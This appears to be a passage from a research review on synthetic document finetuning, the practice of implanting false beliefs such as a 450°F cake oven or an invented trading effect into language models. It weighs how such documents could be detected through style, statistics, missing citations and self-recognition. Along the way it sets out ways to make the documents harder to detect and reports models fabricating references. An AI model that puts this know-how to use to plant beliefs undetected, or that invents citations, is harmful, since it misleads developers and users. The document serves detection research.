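Embeddings also respond to style. Nguyen and colleagues mapped the embeddings of several kinds of training text. Web pages that a model had rephrased in the style of Wikipedia mostly formed a separate cluster, although rephrasing had barely changed their content. SDF documents would be close together on such a map whoever wrote them, because they all discuss one claim, so a fair test would compare them with organic documents on the same subject.

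### Varied texts in a repetitive collection

These results seem to conflict. All 18 models in *SlopBench* used a more varied vocabulary than people, while the models that Schaffelder and Gatt studied ran short of new words. The *SlopBench* result holds even when the texts are of similar length, as the emails were. The models' average email scores on MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety that adjusts for length, ranged from 107.3 to 149.8, compared with 101.5 for the Enron emails.

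MTLD, however, measures variety within a text, while Heaps' law describes how vocabulary grows across a collection. Suppose a model writes ten emails of 100 words each, never repeating a word within an email but using the same 100 words in all ten. Each email is as varied as possible, but the set contains only 100 distinct words. Suppose a person also writes ten 100-word emails, each with only 80 distinct words, and in each email after the first, 40 of those words are new to the set. Each of her emails is less varied than the model's, but together they contain 80 + 9 × 40 = 440 distinct words.

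Mistral Large is a real example of this. Its vocabulary scores ranked in the middle of the 18 models and above the human scores, but it began nine out of ten attempts with the same words. GPT-4o shows a similar contrast in its fitted curves, where its vocabulary is larger than the human one at 2,000 words but much smaller at a million.

A third study appears to contradict the first. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, treat low variety within documents as a sign of synthetic text. They designed a score to tell developers how much of a collection is synthetic before they train on it. The score uses three statistics:

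- the ratio of distinct words to total words;
- how steeply frequency falls from common phrases to rare ones;
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is.

The score is the Mahalanobis distance of these three values from their averages in clean text, which accounts for how much each value normally varies and how the values correlate. Myakala and colleagues tested it on small collections whose synthetic share they knew. The ratio of distinct words alone had a rank correlation of 0.969 with that share (1 would be a perfect ranking), slightly better than the full score's 0.930.

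But the "synthetic" text in this test consisted of six repetitive templates that the researchers had written by hand, and the clean text came from a pool of eight sentences, so a measure of repetition was bound to do well. The result doesn't show that real generators use a limited vocabulary within documents, and it doesn't conflict with *SlopBench*. In a more realistic test, with text from four small language models, the full score reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.97, though each comparison used only 12 clean and 12 generated documents.

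A more basic limitation of the design is that a score for a whole collection can fail to reflect repetition between its documents. Myakala and colleagues compute the statistics for each document, trim the extremes, and average the rest. If every document quoted Sarah Chen, the average would be about the same as if each quoted someone different.

### Words of surprise

Slocum and colleagues also found that words expressing surprise appear much more often in their SDF documents than in C4, the collection of web pages they mix in. This is likely because the documents present a claim that contradicts what readers know, so the generator writes about it as a surprising discovery. One food journalist might call a 450°F oven surprising, but thousands of textbooks, manuals and forum posts shouldn't if they come from a world where everyone bakes at that temperature.

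C4 is a demanding comparison because it includes shop listings, recipes and much other text where words of surprise would be out of place. Organic reports of new findings probably use these words more often than the average web page, so part of the difference may come from the subject rather than the generator. The habit still matters in practice, because asking a trained model about its surprising beliefs often brings up the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who build test models to make sure the generator doesn't describe the claim as surprising.

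### What the remedies leave in place

That advice is an example of the simplest remedy, a list of things to avoid. The team that found all the Sarah Chens added a list of overused names and phrases to its prompts. This works for the items on the list, but someone has to notice them first, and banning the most common choice makes the next one more frequent. If a hypothetical generator chooses one name 30% of the time and another 10%, banning the first raises the second to 10/70, or about 14%.

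The same team also had some success with putting randomly generated names into the prompts. This reduces the overuse of particular names without anyone having to identify them. It doesn't change what the generator writes about each person, so a thousand experts with different names may all give the same kind of quotation. Random choice can also be unrealistic, because real names vary greatly in frequency and depend on where and when people were born. And some names have to stay the same across documents, such as Dr. Elena Marconi's if the universe description credits her with a discovery.

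Finke and colleagues show how much this kind of randomness can reduce repetition. They were trying to improve on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which 59% of the stories contain "once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little". Each of their prompts specified a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature, along with the part of speech and first letter of the story's opening word. The most common four-word phrase appeared in only 7.5% of their stories, though their switch to a newer model may explain some of the improvement.

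Grammar changed less than wording. The share of stories with at least one of the 100 most common templates fell from 100% to 88.9%, and the number of templates per word fell from 0.026 to 0.016. The generator's instructions are also detectable in the stories. It had to take names from a list, and the phrase "a girl named Mia" appeared in 3% of stories, or about 60,000 stories if that rate holds across the dataset. The opening word had to be an adjective, an adverb, a noun or a preposition. If the output followed this rule, no story starts with "the" or "she", which would be very unusual in a collection of human-written stories.

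Adding document types and ideas varies the documents' settings but leaves their shared content unchanged. Donnelly's group had about 15,000 documents for each fact, even with 75 document types. The varied formats may even make the agreement more conspicuous, since recipes, budgets and memoirs don't normally all mention the same detail.

Using several generators helps with habits that differ between models. Schaffelder and Gatt finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of answers and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on unseen human answers. The original model's perplexity was 8.33. Perplexity was 11.04 after training on the model's own answers, 6.88 after training on answers by four small models, and 4.34 after training on human answers. The mixture of generators therefore approximated human writing better than the single generator did, but a large gap remained.

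The effect on variety was less consistent. Schaffelder and Gatt scored the overlap of words and short phrases between a model's answers, on a scale where 100 means no overlap. Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.2 after training on answers by one large model and 61.7 after training on answers by four, about the same as after training on human answers (61.5). The 8B model did not improve with the mixture, scoring 53.7 with one source and 53.0 with four. Mixing generators will not remove habits that they all share. On one follow-up email in *SlopBench*, 78% of the models opened with the same five words, although the models came from 11 companies.

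Starting each document from a different organic text, as Nguyen and colleagues did, reduces repetition during generation. An SDF pipeline could do this by having the generator work the false claim into existing web pages. The names, anecdotes and digressions would then vary as much as they do on the web. The passages about the claim would still have to agree with each other and would still be in the generator's style.

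### How weak signals add up

Frequencies become informative when there are enough documents to count. In the earlier example of total variation distance (TV), 30% of machine texts and 20% of human texts contained the word "tapestry". With a single text, the best rule is to call it machine-written if the word appears. This mislabels 20% of human texts and misses 70% of machine texts, so it's wrong 45% of the time when both sources are equally likely. No rule can do better if this word is the only difference. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the general formula for the lowest possible error, (1 − TV)/2, which is 0.45 for a TV of 0.1.

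Now suppose there are 100 texts, all from one source. A machine would use the word in 30 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6, and people would use it in 20, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Answering "machine" whenever the count reaches 25 would be wrong about 12% of the time. With 1,000 texts, the averages are 300 and 200 and the standard deviations only 14 and 13, so mistakes almost disappear. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of texts, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

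A formula gives a minimum for any kind of difference, even if no one knows which word to count. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that the human and the machine source give to a text x, and let TVₙ be the total variation distance between sets of n independent texts. The derivation takes four steps.

1. At each x, take the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). These smaller values add up to 1 − TV, which is the overlap between the sources. The larger values add up to 1 + TV, because the two sums together must make 2.

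2. Let A be the sum of √(P(x)·Q(x)) over all texts. The product P·Q is also the smaller value times the larger one, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives A² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV².

3. The probability of a set of independent texts is the product of their separate probabilities. The sum A for sets of n texts is therefore Aⁿ.

4. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. The overlap for sets of n texts, 1 − TVₙ, is therefore at most Aⁿ, and by step 2 at most (1 − TV²)^(n/2).

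Rearranging the last line gives

TVₙ ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

For a TV of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.395 at n = 100 and 0.993 at n = 1,000. By Schnell's formula, the best detector is then wrong at most 30% of the time with 100 documents and at most 0.3% of the time with 1,000. The bound is loose, since counting "tapestry" in 100 texts gave an error of only 12%. For ten documents the bound is 0.05, which is less than the distance of 0.1 for a single document.

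*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* gives the exact long-run rate. For large n, 1 − TVₙ shrinks roughly as exp(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information. To find C, one replaces the square root in step 2 with P^α · Q^(1−α), chooses the α between 0 and 1 that makes the sum smallest, and takes the negative logarithm of that sum. The paper also concludes that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number of documents needed. The formula above guarantees a distance of 0.99 with 917 documents if TV is 0.1, with about 3,700 if it is 0.05, and with about 92,000 if it is 0.01, which is more than twice the size of a typical SDF collection.

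Detecting synthetic text takes far fewer documents when a mark never occurs in organic text. If a made-up name appears in 10% of synthetic documents and nowhere else, the total variation distance is again at least 0.1, but a single occurrence is now enough to identify the corpus as synthetic. The chance of finding at least one in 44 synthetic documents is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or 99%.

Combining evidence from many documents matters when the marks in each one are weak, as in text from base models or human text that a model has lightly edited. It also matters for readers that are worse at detection than a purpose-built detector. For documents that today's best detectors catch 97% of the time, one is usually enough.

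### Watermarks

A watermark is a weak signal that a developer deliberately adds to generated text so that the signal can be summed later. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* describes a scheme in which the generator divides its vocabulary into a green list and a red list before it writes each token. The division depends on a hash of the preceding tokens, which is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens. The generator then slightly favours green tokens. Readers typically notice nothing, but anyone who knows the hash function can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

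Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each token, and the watermark raises the share of green tokens in the text from 50% to 60%. A 25-token sentence would then have 15 green tokens, where an unmarked one would have 12.5 on average. The standard deviation is 2.5, so a count of 15 could easily be chance. A 500-token document would have 300 green tokens instead of 250, with a standard deviation of 11. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a million.

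Watermarks are easier to sum than accidental signatures because the developer knows exactly what to count and how often it should occur by chance. However, Sadasivan's group defeated both watermarks and ordinary detectors by having another model paraphrase the text, which replaces many of the tokens that carry the signal.

### Dependence, dilution and unknown groups

The calculation assumes that the documents are independent, and SDF documents aren't. If five documents come from the same idea and are almost copies, they provide little more evidence than one. If each five were exact copies, 1,000 documents would count as 200, and for a TV of 0.1 the guaranteed distance would drop from 0.993 to 0.634. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points to a more general version of the theorem that covers dependent samples by dividing them into subsets.

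Dependence between documents can also be evidence, as with the expert whose name appeared in every article. Copies add little evidence to a count of the word "tapestry", but having so many copies is itself unusual. Which effect is larger depends on whether the detector examines each document separately and adds up the results or compares the documents with each other.

Ordinary text in the same collection weakens the signal more predictably. If a share s of the documents is synthetic, the distance between a random document from the mixture and an organic one is s × TV. Slocum's group mixes synthetic documents with an equal number of web pages, which would reduce a TV of 0.1 to 0.05. The roughly 3,700 documents needed at 0.05 are a small part of the group's 80,000. But if someone hid 40,000 synthetic documents in a collection of 40 million, s would be 0.001 and the distance would be 0.0001.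 Even with all 40 million documents, the formula guarantees a distance of only 0.18.

The number is this small because all 40 million documents were pooled. A search for pages about baking cakes might return 50,000, including all 40,000 synthetic ones. Within that group s is 0.8, and detection is near-certain by the formula. Dilution is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when a detector has no way to group related documents. SDF documents share a subject, so sorting by subject is an obvious way to find them.

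Sorting is less helpful when nobody knows which subject to check. A test with a false-positive rate of 1%, applied to 10,000 subjects, will wrongly flag about 100. The true false-positive rate may be higher, because the 1% figure depends on having an accurate baseline for organic writing on each subject. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. It varies with genre, age, education and native language, and it changes over time.

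More documents make every difference between corpora easier to detect, including differences unrelated to whether a machine wrote the text. A thousand legal contracts differ so consistently from a thousand news stories that a detector calibrated on news could classify the contracts as synthetic with near-total confidence. Myakala and colleagues tried to avoid this by fitting a separate baseline for each kind of text. When they set the threshold on the same few documents as the baseline, the score still flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, well above the intended 5%. When they set it on separate documents, the false alarm rates for all six kinds of text were between 4.4% and 6.7%. However, except for the source code, these clean documents also came from templates, so the result is only weak evidence of how the method would perform on real contracts or medical notes.

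## Missing citations, invented authorities and absent corroboration

A detector can measure wording and repetition from the documents alone, but it needs other text to check what they refer to. Suppose a psychologist publishes a real study of stock traders in 2018. Her name already appears on a dissertation and a few earlier papers. Her university issues a press release, and newspapers cover the study that week. Over the next five years, other researchers cite it, one team fails to replicate part of it, and a textbook gives it a paragraph. The study also turns up in texts about other things, such as a podcast listing or a student essay that misspells her name. Different people wrote these texts for different reasons, and a reader can follow the references from one to another.

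Researchers have closely measured how often language models cite works that don't exist. No study has yet tested whether other forms of corroboration, such as the spread of coverage over time or the number of passing mentions, can help detect synthetic documents. The idea that a lack of such corroboration would reveal them is therefore an inference.

### A discovery with no outside record

The universe description about Dr. Elena Marconi and the stock traders, from Slocum and colleagues, imitates a trail of corroboration. In it, Marconi discovers in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, an effect called "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring". The Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute confirms the effect in 14 million retail trades from 2019 to 2023. A Stanford neuroscientist, Dr. James Chen, finds the mechanism in brain scans, and a Swiss hedge fund, Aurelius Capital,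 uses the effect to improve its predictions by 23%.

These four sources can appear in any of the 40,000 documents, and they also appear in the trained model's answers. Its response to a request to repair a trading algorithm cited Marconi and the Oxford institute. Its answer on whether finance students should take psychology courses cited all four sources with their exact figures. Even its estimate of graduate programmes' tuition revenue mentioned Chen's scans and the hedge fund's 23%.

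A real literature on a five-year-old effect would be more varied. Some study would have found a different result, such as a 4% improvement, someone would have proposed another name for the effect, and at least one economist would have rejected it entirely. The generator may invent extra sources for one document, but it writes each document separately, so the others will cite those sources only by coincidence.

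Looking up the names would give mixed results. Stanford exists, and there are many people called James Chen. Traders commonly use the price levels in the description (23.6%, 38.2% and 61.8%). Slocum and colleagues edited a copy of Llama by another method, and it still suggested trading alerts at those levels without using the false claim. The name of the effect is a better search term, because it should be frequent in the synthetic documents and absent everywhere else.

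A developer can also leave the experts out. Slocum and colleagues revised their documents to cite famous people and institutions, plausible fictional ones or none at all, and training instilled the claims about equally well in each case. Removing invented experts eliminates untraceable names, but the claim still lacks coverage in other sources. Citing real authorities creates a different problem because readers can check them. In one synthetic conversation about cakes, the assistant cites Wayne Gisslen's textbook "Professional Baking" and material from two culinary schools to support baking at 450°F. Anyone who opened the textbook would presumably find a lower, ordinary temperature.

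### References that lead nowhere

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked the 26 models to supply it without web search. They looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar and checked near matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the search couldn't find. The rate was 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model, and 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to answer about half the time. When Opus did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. The overall rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%.

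References to real papers often contained errors too. When the title and an identifier led to the same real paper, the journal was correct 97% of the time but the author list only 52%. Models typically kept the first author and made up the other names. One answer combined the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote the documents for most of the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Naser scored each of the 69,557 citations from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a record in one of three databases. 48.8% of Haiku's citations failed with a pass mark of 80, but only 19.2% failed with a pass mark of 65. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a model with web search checked 75 citations with scores between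 65 and 79, from all ten models, and judged 71 of them real.

At that rate, an academic paper by Haiku with 20 references would contain about four that don't exist. A paper about an invented discovery should contain more, since Naser asked about subjects that have a real literature. No genuine study of Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring exists, so any reference that directly supports it must be false.

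Many synthetic documents will contain no references. Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for them. A forum post or recipe without references looks normal, so this kind of evidence is mostly limited to papers, textbooks and encyclopedia entries.

Real references also tend to recur more often than fabricated ones. In Naser's data, titles that only one model cited matched a database record 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models cited. When Topaz and colleagues tested models on 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, models that fabricated a replacement generally invented a different one. In an SDF corpus, however, recurrence doesn't indicate that a source is real, because the documents share their invented sources.

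A model can't search a database during training, but the text of a citation may be enough to raise suspicion. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of that text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. It reached an AUROC of 0.876, and 0.893 on Haiku's citations when trained without them. Only 5% of the citations that failed to match used "et al.", compared with 22% of the others. But the classifier's training labels were based on the stricter pass mark, so part of its success may come from detecting real papers cited with garbled details.

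### Fabricated references in organic text

People now publish fabricated references as well, usually after copying them from a model. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers from four collections. Some titles have always been impossible to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the study counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. It estimates that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. By August of that year, these made up 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, a biology collection, and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law.

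Most affected papers had a few bad references among many good ones. One missing title is therefore weak evidence that a whole document is synthetic. Stronger evidence would be a paper whose references were all bad for its central claim but good for its background, as one would expect if the discovery were invented.

Checking authors or journals alone helps less. In one of the four collections, Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in fabricated references were only 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match someone with a publication record. Those who did match were more prominent than usual, with 58.3% more citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which every fabricated citation named a real journal, and only the article was invented.

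Automatic checkers also make mistakes. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR ran one on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant false-positive rate.

### Events that never happened

Some research needs documents that no outside record corroborates. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wanted to study how models memorise facts, so they needed facts that no model could have seen before. They had GPT-4o write 100 short premises, each from a few random words and a year. They told it to avoid science-fiction themes such as time travel and suggested events that could have happened but never did. GPT-4o expanded each premise into a sheet of invented people, places, dates and causes, then used it to write 15 documents, including news articles, social media feeds and corporate manuals. One event involves AI-driven ice cream carts,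 and another involves a sound-absorbing moat at Lake Ypsilon. The prompt for encyclopedia entries asked for references and links, which GPT-4o had to invent.

Making the events both fictional and distinct was difficult. GPT-4o wrote 7,500 questions about the documents, then tried to answer them without seeing the documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discarded exact duplicates and the questions it answered correctly, which left only 3,036.

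They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events. Its accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. On questions about the other events, it rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%. Some of the improvement came from a flaw in the test. "Western and Eastern" was an option in about a third of the questions, and the model learned to stop choosing it. Without those cases, the model still learned to answer 21% of the questions it had first got wrong about the training events and 19% of those about the other events.

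Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that the documents about different events overlap more than they intended. Inventing more events, each with its own names and places, therefore may not produce the variety of a real record.

### Looking for the 450°F oven

The gap can be large when a supposed fact is part of everyday life, as the cake claim shows. The table below lists what one would expect to find in a large web corpus. It is based on general knowledge of baking and the SDF pipeline, since nobody has published such a count.

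| Kind of text | If 450°F were standard | What the synthetic set can supply | What existing text probably contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | The figure in most cake recipes, without comment | Recipes with the figure, often with a reason for it | About 350°F |
| Oven manuals | A cake setting near 450°F | Manuals for invented ovens | Lower settings for cakes |
| Old cookbooks | A hot or very hot oven, going back generations | Imitations, if the developer asks for them | A moderate oven |
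| Recipes from abroad | About 230°C, or gas mark 8 | Little, because the documents are in English and use Fahrenheit | About 180°C, or gas mark 4 |
| Requests for help | Raw cakes from people who set the oven to 350°F | A few invented posts | Burnt cakes from ovens that run too hot |

The other parts of the claim would leave traces too. Slocum and colleagues have bakers add a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter, which is a whole two-ounce bottle. If that were normal, home bakers would complain about the cost and shops would sell vanilla in much larger bottles.

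A developer could ask the generator for more of these texts, including a convincing cookbook from 1931, but removing existing texts is much harder. Suppose a model's pretraining data contained a million pages that give an oven temperature for cakes, and 5,000 of them gave 450°F. (Both numbers are invented.) Adding 40,000 synthetic documents that give 450°F would raise its share from 0.5% to 4.3%, but a standard practice should appear in most of the pages. This comparison covers only the evidence in the data, not how the model uses it.

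How the figure appears may be as informative as how often. Most organic pages that mention a cake's oven temperature give it in one line of a recipe. SDF documents are each built around a key fact, so they are more likely to explain or defend the temperature. A detector could compare how often a claim is mentioned in passing with how often it is a document's main subject.

### When silence is uninformative

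How much a missing trail should count against a claim depends on how many mentions one expected. If the expected number is λ and the mentions are independent, the probability of finding none is

P(no mentions | the claim is true) = e^(−λ)

Suppose that if Marconi's discovery were real, we would expect 20 mentions of it in the web text a model trained on. The chance of finding none would then be about two in a billion.

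That figure is too confident, because a single cause can remove all the mentions at once. The corpus might lack finance journals, for instance, because they are behind paywalls. If there is a 10% chance of something like this, the probability of silence becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−20) ≈ 0.1

The corpus will not mention an invented discovery, but there is also about a 10% chance that it won't mention a real one, because it may lack the topic. By Bayes' rule, finding no mentions therefore divides the odds that the discovery is real by about ten, and expecting 200 mentions instead of 20 would hardly change that. For a claim about cakes, 10% is far too high, since a web corpus without recipes would be very strange. Existing pages also contradict the claim directly, which is stronger evidence than a lack of mentions.

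For very recent events λ is close to zero, so corroboration is almost certain to be missing whether the claim is true or false, and its absence doesn't change the odds. For example, one false claim from Slocum and colleagues is that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Llama's pretraining data ends before that date, so it contains nothing that contradicts the claim. The data does contradict their false claim that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, because it includes text reporting that the amendment failed.

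The same applies to private events. A small company's internal policy or a conversation between two colleagues may leave no public record even if it is real. The fictional company in the documents by Donnelly and colleagues could be missing from the web for this reason.

A recent date can explain the lack of corroboration only for the event itself. A senior professor's discovery last month still implies decades of earlier papers, and a referendum implies a campaign. The date also stops being an explanation once a model's pretraining data extends far enough past the event. For example, a model with pretraining data from later in 2025 would have read that Indonesia joined BRICS that January.

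## Whether language models recognise machine-written text, including their own

A language model training on a collection of documents can judge whether they are synthetic only from the text and what it learned earlier, while a person can also run a detector, count names or search for a missing study. Slocum and colleagues had models rate how machine-written 40 SDF documents seemed. The original Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents for most claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic.

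After training, models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original Llama did. For some of the more plausible claims, such as the one about the Kansas referendum, they rated the documents as more realistic than web pages from C4. That standard is easy to exceed, since C4 contains many shop listings and page fragments that hardly read like a person's writing.

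A rating of this kind doesn't show whether a document looked synthetic because of its style or because it recommends a 450°F oven. Training could affect both judgements, since the model comes to accept the claim and also sees thousands of documents in the same style. To help separate the two effects, each trained model could rate documents that the same generator wrote about a different false claim.

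Developers revise the documents partly to make them more realistic, but the effect depended on which model rated them. Further rounds of revision barely changed the original Llama's ratings, while the trained models rated the documents as slightly more realistic. Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as more synthetic. Perhaps revision replaces a few crude mistakes with more of the generator's polished style, which only a stronger model recognises. Claude 4 Sonnet may also recognise that style better than Llama does because Anthropic also made Claude 3.5 Haiku, the usual generator in these experiments.

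### Detection improves with capability

High ratings alone don't show that a model can tell synthetic text from organic text, because a model that called everything synthetic would also give high ratings. Desai and colleagues measured accuracy on both kinds, using 860 documents and 72 models released since July 2024. The sample included human text that a model had polished and stories that people had retold from a model's ideas. When asked who wrote the prose, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Across 61 of the models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a general index of capability.

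Llama 3.3 70B came out in December 2024, so it was probably poor at judging text in general. But SDF documents are easier to judge than the mixed cases in that sample, and many contain claims that were doubtful given the information available to Llama.

Dates can mislead even a strong model. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. When it used the same argument on text that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. A synthetic cookbook dated 1931 might be mistaken for human writing in this way. But dates rarely decided the verdict. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its verdicts on the prose.

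Some models can also detect where a text's ideas came from. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas in 98% of the stories that people had retold in their own words from a model's outline, compared with 64% for Opus 5.5 and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. Paying people to rewrite SDF documents therefore might not hide their origin from every model, because the subject of each document would still come from the generator.

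### Tests of self-recognition

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text by people or other models. Early studies disagreed about whether models have it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from human text, both in pairs and one text at a time. The same year, Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick their own answer from several, and found that they mostly picked the one they judged best. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B Instruct could pick its own text from a pair, but did worse when the two texts had similar lengths.

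Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and answered whether it had written each one. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

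Most of the models rarely claimed a text as their own, but GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% that a model would score by claiming everything. This score probably belongs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that claimed most of the long texts.

A model can have some self-recognition even if its accuracy is below 90%. If a model labelled 60% of its own texts and 20% of all other texts as its own, it would clearly be detecting something, yet its accuracy would be only 78%. The F1 score is more informative here because it combines the share of its own texts that a model identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct. The hypothetical model would score 35%, and a model that labelled every text as its own would score 18%. All ten models tested scored below 30%, so any ability they had was weak.

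Bai and colleagues also gave the models a list of all ten and asked which had written each text. The models were right just over 10% of the time, about the same as chance. Only four models ever named themselves as the author of a long text, and five did so for a short one. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the long texts but received 97.7% of the guesses. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right about all of its own texts but wrong about the other 90%.

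Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are far better at naming the source, but part of this bias remains, since Opus 5.5 often attributes text by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, used an easier comparison. They gave 18 models the first 128 characters of a human text to continue, then paired each continuation with what the person had written. In one version, the model had to say which of the two texts it had written. In the other, it saw one pair as an example and had to match the texts in a second pair to the same two writers. The second version doesn't require self-recognition, because a reader can match the styles without knowing who either writer is. Three people who tried a pilot got every answer right.

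On most of the 15 abilities in *AwarenessBench*, the models' average score was 22–46% of the way from chance to perfect. If self-recognition fell in that range, their average accuracy on it was 61–73%. A model could score well on this test just by telling machine text from human text, because the other writer was always a person. Bai's group prevented this by using only machine-written texts.

### How format and quality change the answer

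St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, suggest that much of the disagreement comes from such choices. They tested 21 models on article summaries, general chat, safety questions and code. Models were typically more accurate when comparing two texts than when judging one. They were also more accurate when the text appeared in a user's message than when it was presented as their own earlier reply.

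Perceived quality had a large effect on whether models recognised their own text. They recognised it almost perfectly against text from much weaker models, but often chose the other text when a stronger model had written it. St. Amand and colleagues also asked the models which text was better, using almost the same wording as the recognition question. When the models compared pairs, their preference for their own text accounted for 61–89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the kind of text.

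Differences in quality don't fully explain the results. The analysis estimated how well each model would recognise its own text against a rival of equal standing on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. With pairs of texts in a user's message, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations. With single texts presented as the model's earlier replies, it was above 50% for only eight of 12, and all 12 estimates were within five percentage points of chance. Training documents also come one at a time, with no rival text on the same subject for comparison.

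A longer text contains more evidence of who wrote it, but in Bai's test the extra length mainly made some models more confident in a wrong answer. Length can also be a clue if one writer tends to write more than the other, which would explain why Llama 3 8B did worse with texts of similar length.

### A signal in the model's predictions

A model might process its own text differently without being able to report having written it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in the entropy of a model's predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it sees it:

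H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability the model gives to v. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct processed its own chat answers, the median entropy was 0.02 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A model has this entropy when it gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3%. On web pages from C4, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens.

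Much of that gap could come from differences between chat answers and web pages. G. and Lindsey therefore had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read each other's answers. All five had the lowest entropy on their own answers. If authorship made no difference and the five results were independent, this would happen about once in 3,000 times. In a comparison of model sizes, the effect was almost zero at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

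A model doesn't need a concept of itself to produce this pattern. Part of the effect seems to come from surprise, the negative log probability S = −log p that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and measured the entropy before (H) and after (H′). The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

As an invented example, suppose a is 0.3, β is 0 and H is 0.5 nats. A token with a surprise of 1 nat raises the entropy by 30%, to 0.65 nats, while one with a surprise of 0.5 nats leaves it unchanged. When a model samples from its own predictions, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero. Text from another writer tends to contain more tokens to which the model gave low probability, and these raise its uncertainty about what follows.

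a was similar in every setting, but β was strongly negative in chat format and near zero elsewhere. With a β of −0.2, the two tokens in the example would give entropies of 0.55 and 0.40. A model's entropy therefore falls as it reads an ordinary reply in chat format, even when each token is only as surprising as expected. To check that surprise causally affects entropy, G. and Lindsey pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with higher surprise, and its entropy rose.

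This signal comes from post-training. The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same answers. Published checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, show when the gap appears. The base model had essentially none. After supervised finetuning on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text only where the format marked the text as the assistant's reply. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the gap also appeared in text with no chat format, and reinforcement learning widened it. SDF documents usually have no chat format, so a model would need these later stages before this signal could identify such documents as its own.

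### Why the signal may not reach the answer

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers about whether they had written a text with classifications based on their activations. They showed Qwen3-8B one text at a time, written either by Qwen3-8B or by another writer, and asked whether it had written the text. They then classified the text from the model's last-layer activations, without using its answer. For each writer, they found the main directions in which the activations varied across that writer's texts, and they assigned a new text to the writer whose directions fitted its activations better.

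| Other writer | Accuracy of Qwen's answers | Accuracy from its activations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.2% | 99.5% |
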